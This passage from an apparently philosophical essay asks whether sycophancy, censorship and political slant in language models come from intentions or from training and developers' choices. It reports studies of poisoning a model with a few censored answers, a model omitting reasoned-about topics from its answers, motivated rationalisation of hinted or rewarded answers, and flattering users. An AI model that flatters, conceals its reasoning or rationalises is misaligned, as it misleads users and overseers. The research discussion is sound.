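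The regulations and the audits also give us evidence of this intention that doesn't depend on the refusals. In Don's case there was no such evidence. So an intention helps explain where censored models distort, but it belongs to officials and developers.

In some cases the model has little to do with the distortion. Noels and colleagues distinguish refusals that a model composes from error messages and fixed texts, which probably come from a separate filter. If a company's filter blocks a question about a dissident, we don't need to suppose that the model has any aim.

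In other cases, the developer's intention works through training. Naseh and colleagues tested how little training this would take. They trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples meant to improve its reasoning, plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests were largely unaffected. With only ten, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten contained the same refusal.

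The model also censored more questions on ten other sensitive topics, and it more often answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. The researchers had chosen to target Taiwan, but the other changes depended on how the model generalised. Pan and Xu mention a possibly similar case, which DeepSeek's developers presumably did not intend. The model refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

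### Political slant that no developer chose

A model can favour a government without its developer wanting it to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found extensive overlap in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but in 3% to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who avoided those sites would still collect most of the material.

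They then further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

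The officials who wrote the scripts intended to influence newspaper readers, but Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on language models has so far been unintentional. An American company whose model praises Chinese institutions more warmly in Chinese need not have decided anything about China.

This suggests a way to tell whether a distortion comes from text or from a developer's restrictions. Slant from text should depend heavily on the language of the question, whoever built the model, which fits the favourable answers that Waight and colleagues found in American models. Deliberate restrictions should depend more on who built the model, even when the question is in another language, which fits the refusals that Pan and Xu measured. The test is imperfect because developers can also concentrate their restrictions on one language, as R1's results in Farsi suggest.

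Flattery about relationships probably has more in common with this unintended slant. Raters who preferred a sympathetic reply were trying to choose the better one. If their choices made a model flatter users about quarrels, they did not intend it.

Developers also deliberately choose which faults to correct. Anthropic chose to reduce sycophancy about relationships before sycophancy about spirituality. If users now get more flattery about their faith than they would have if Anthropic had started with spirituality, that choice partly explains it, even though nobody at the company wanted the flattery.

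### Models that argue for a conclusion already reached

None of this rules out an intention in the model itself. Models sometimes behave as if they had a goal. They agree more with users who sound more certain, as someone trying to please might. In the 72 cases that Qiu and colleagues found, R1 wrote about a topic in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer, which looks like concealment. But training that judged only the final answers could produce the same result, and so could a filter between the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek hasn't made clear whether it uses such a filter.

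Better evidence comes from models that write arguments for an answer they reached in some other way. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They also trained probes, classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, and these could predict motivated reasoning before the model had started writing it.

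If the answer is largely settled in advance, the written reasoning is a defence of that answer, not how the model reached it. The mother at the trial may do something similar when she explains away her son's fingerprints, but defending a settled answer need not involve an intention. A model might do it because the hint makes option B more likely, which makes an argument for B a more likely continuation. A model could learn this pattern from ordinary text, since written arguments usually support the conclusion stated at the end. The hint also need not express what anyone wants to hear, so following it isn't necessarily an attempt to please.

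Training can determine which conclusion a model defends. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models trained towards opposite choices rationalised whichever choice had earned reward. If those models had anything like a purpose, the reward set its direction.

Models don't seem to copy every kind of motivated reasoning found in people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models. When given no persona, the models did not appear to reason as the human participants had. This is some evidence against a general tendency to protect favoured conclusions. It has less bearing on flattery, because the human studies were about political attitudes, and a model without a persona may have no political side to protect.

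### Selecting a case and carrying out a selection

If training led the chatbot to adopt the goal of pleasing its user about the quarrel but not about the painkiller, the chatbot may really have had an intention, but that intention doesn't explain why it flattered the user only about the quarrel.

The same can be true of a person. A manager tells a shop assistant to compliment customers who try on coats but to be frank with those who try on shoes, because people return shoes that don't fit. The assistant's compliments are fully intentional, and his intention explains why he switches to praising the cut of a coat when the customer dislikes the colour. But he flatters people about coats and not about shoes because the manager made that selection.

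Then the shop begins to sell hats, and the manager gives no instructions about them. The assistant notices that people trying on hats are often unsure of themselves and tend to buy when complimented. He wants to make sales, so he begins to flatter them, and this time the selection is his own.

Some invented numbers show how little an intention of the first kind would explain about a model. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 80% of the conversations in which it intends to please the user and in 5% of the others. If it forms the intention in a share *s* of conversations on some subject, its rate of sycophancy there is

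0.8*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.05 + 0.75*s*.

*s* would have to be about 27% to match the 25% rate of sycophancy that Anthropic found for relationships, and about 2.7% to match the rate of about 7% for other subjects. The intention would then account for most of the sycophancy about relationships, but it would have to form ten times as often in those conversations as elsewhere. That difference needs explaining as much as the original one did. If differences in starting odds and reward explain it, then training selected where the distortion occurs, and the intention only produces it there.

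An intention selects where distortion occurs when the difference between two cases could lead to distortion only through somebody's aim. The shop assistant's wish to sell is the only reason customers' uncertainty about hats leads him to flatter them. The Chinese government's dislike of a subject leads to stock refusals only because officials and developers act on it. The cases of the quarrel and the painkiller don't meet this condition, because training could have made the model likely to respond to messages about quarrels with flattery without giving it any aim.

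### Treating an exchange as support or as fact-finding

Bermúdez's reply about framing suggests another possibility, that the chatbot treated the quarrel as a request for support and the question about the painkiller as a request for facts. A developer who trains a model to be warm may give it something like the wish to be loyal that Bermúdez ascribes to the trusting husband. The general premise would be that a supportive assistant comforts people in distress, and the particular premise would be that this user is in distress.

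Researchers could test whether framing affects sycophancy by taking messages about quarrels and messages about medicines, and sending each with two different added sentences. In one, the user would say she wants support, and in the other, that she is collecting facts for a professional. If sycophancy depended mainly on the added sentence, and differed little between quarrels and medicines when the sentence was the same, framing would explain more of the sycophancy than the subject does.

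Such a result would still not show that the model had an intention. In ordinary text, sympathy often follows a request for support, and raters may have rewarded it there, so the frame could make flattery more likely without any intention. Bermúdez says that his view requires forming an intention to be in some sense an autonomous mental act. To apply his reply to a model, we would need to find something whose absence would stop the flattery even if the frame stayed the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues weakened sycophantic praise by changing a model's internal activity, so flattery depends on something inside the model that researchers can identify. But that could just as easily be a habit of praising people as an intention to please them.

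### Finding another way to the same end

Someone with an intention will usually try other means when the first one fails. Talbott's definition of intentional action doesn't require consciousness, so it gives a reason to look for the same behavior in a model.

Suppose that when a user makes a mistaken claim, a model openly agrees in 60% of its replies, avoids mentioning the mistake in 10% and corrects it in 30%. Researchers then tell the model that the user's screen will delete any sentence that expresses agreement. If the model stops agreeing openly and its other replies keep their relative odds, it will avoid mentioning the mistake in 10/40 = 25% of its replies and correct it in 75%. If it has the goal of leaving the user pleased, it should mostly switch to avoidance. A result of 70% avoidance and 30% correction would mean that avoidance had replaced nearly all the open agreement as a way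 of pleasing the user.

The researchers would need a comparison in which the screen deletes something irrelevant, such as dates, because any unusual instruction might change a model's behaviour. They would also need to consider whether training had taught the model to be evasive whenever it couldn't agree, since this second habit would produce the same figures. The test would therefore be more convincing if its subjects and obstacles hadn't appeared in training.

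Comparing different models can't provide this evidence. Noels and colleagues found that models tended either to refuse questions or to leave out important facts, but rarely did both. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, for example, seldom refused questions about Chinese political figures but had a high rate of omission. This pattern doesn't establish that one aim was pursued by two means, because different companies built the models and the researchers could look for omissions only in the answers the models gave. Showing a change of means would require the same model to turn from refusal to omission when something prevented it from refusing.

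Philosophers disagree about whether even a successful test of this kind would establish an intention. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. On this view, a model that kept finding new ways to please its users would count as intending to please them. Ned Block argued that a machine could pass a purely behavioural test of intelligence without being intelligent, by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Language models don't work this way, but his objection is a good reason to examine how they produce their behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. We can ask what selects the subjects where distortion occurs without settling this dispute, because a model could have an intention in Dennett's sense even if training selected those subjects.

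A different experiment could test whether a model's own goal selects the subjects, as the assistant's did with hats. Researchers could invent two board games and write messages in which a player of each makes a mistaken claim about the rules. They would tell the model that players of the first game give low ratings to replies that correct them and players of the second give high ones, then swap the descriptions in half of the trials. If the model flattered whichever players were said to dislike correction, the difference would have to come from the information about ratings, because training could not have attached flattery to either game. The best explanation might then be that the model was seeking approval and had worked out where flattery would get it.

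The model might also take the description as a hint about how its developer wanted it to behave. To check this, the researchers could tell it in some trials that the ratings would go to a different chatbot. A model that wanted approval for itself should then have less reason to flatter, but one following a hint might flatter just as much.

If the model passed, training would probably still explain why it had the goal of winning approval. That wouldn't make the goal irrelevant, any more than the shop assistant's upbringing makes his wish to sell irrelevant to why he praises hats. But passing would only show that a model can select subjects this way when someone tells it what users reward, and nobody does that in an ordinary conversation about a quarrel. Researchers would still have to show that the model itself estimates how the user will react, and that changing only this estimate changes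 whether it flatters her.
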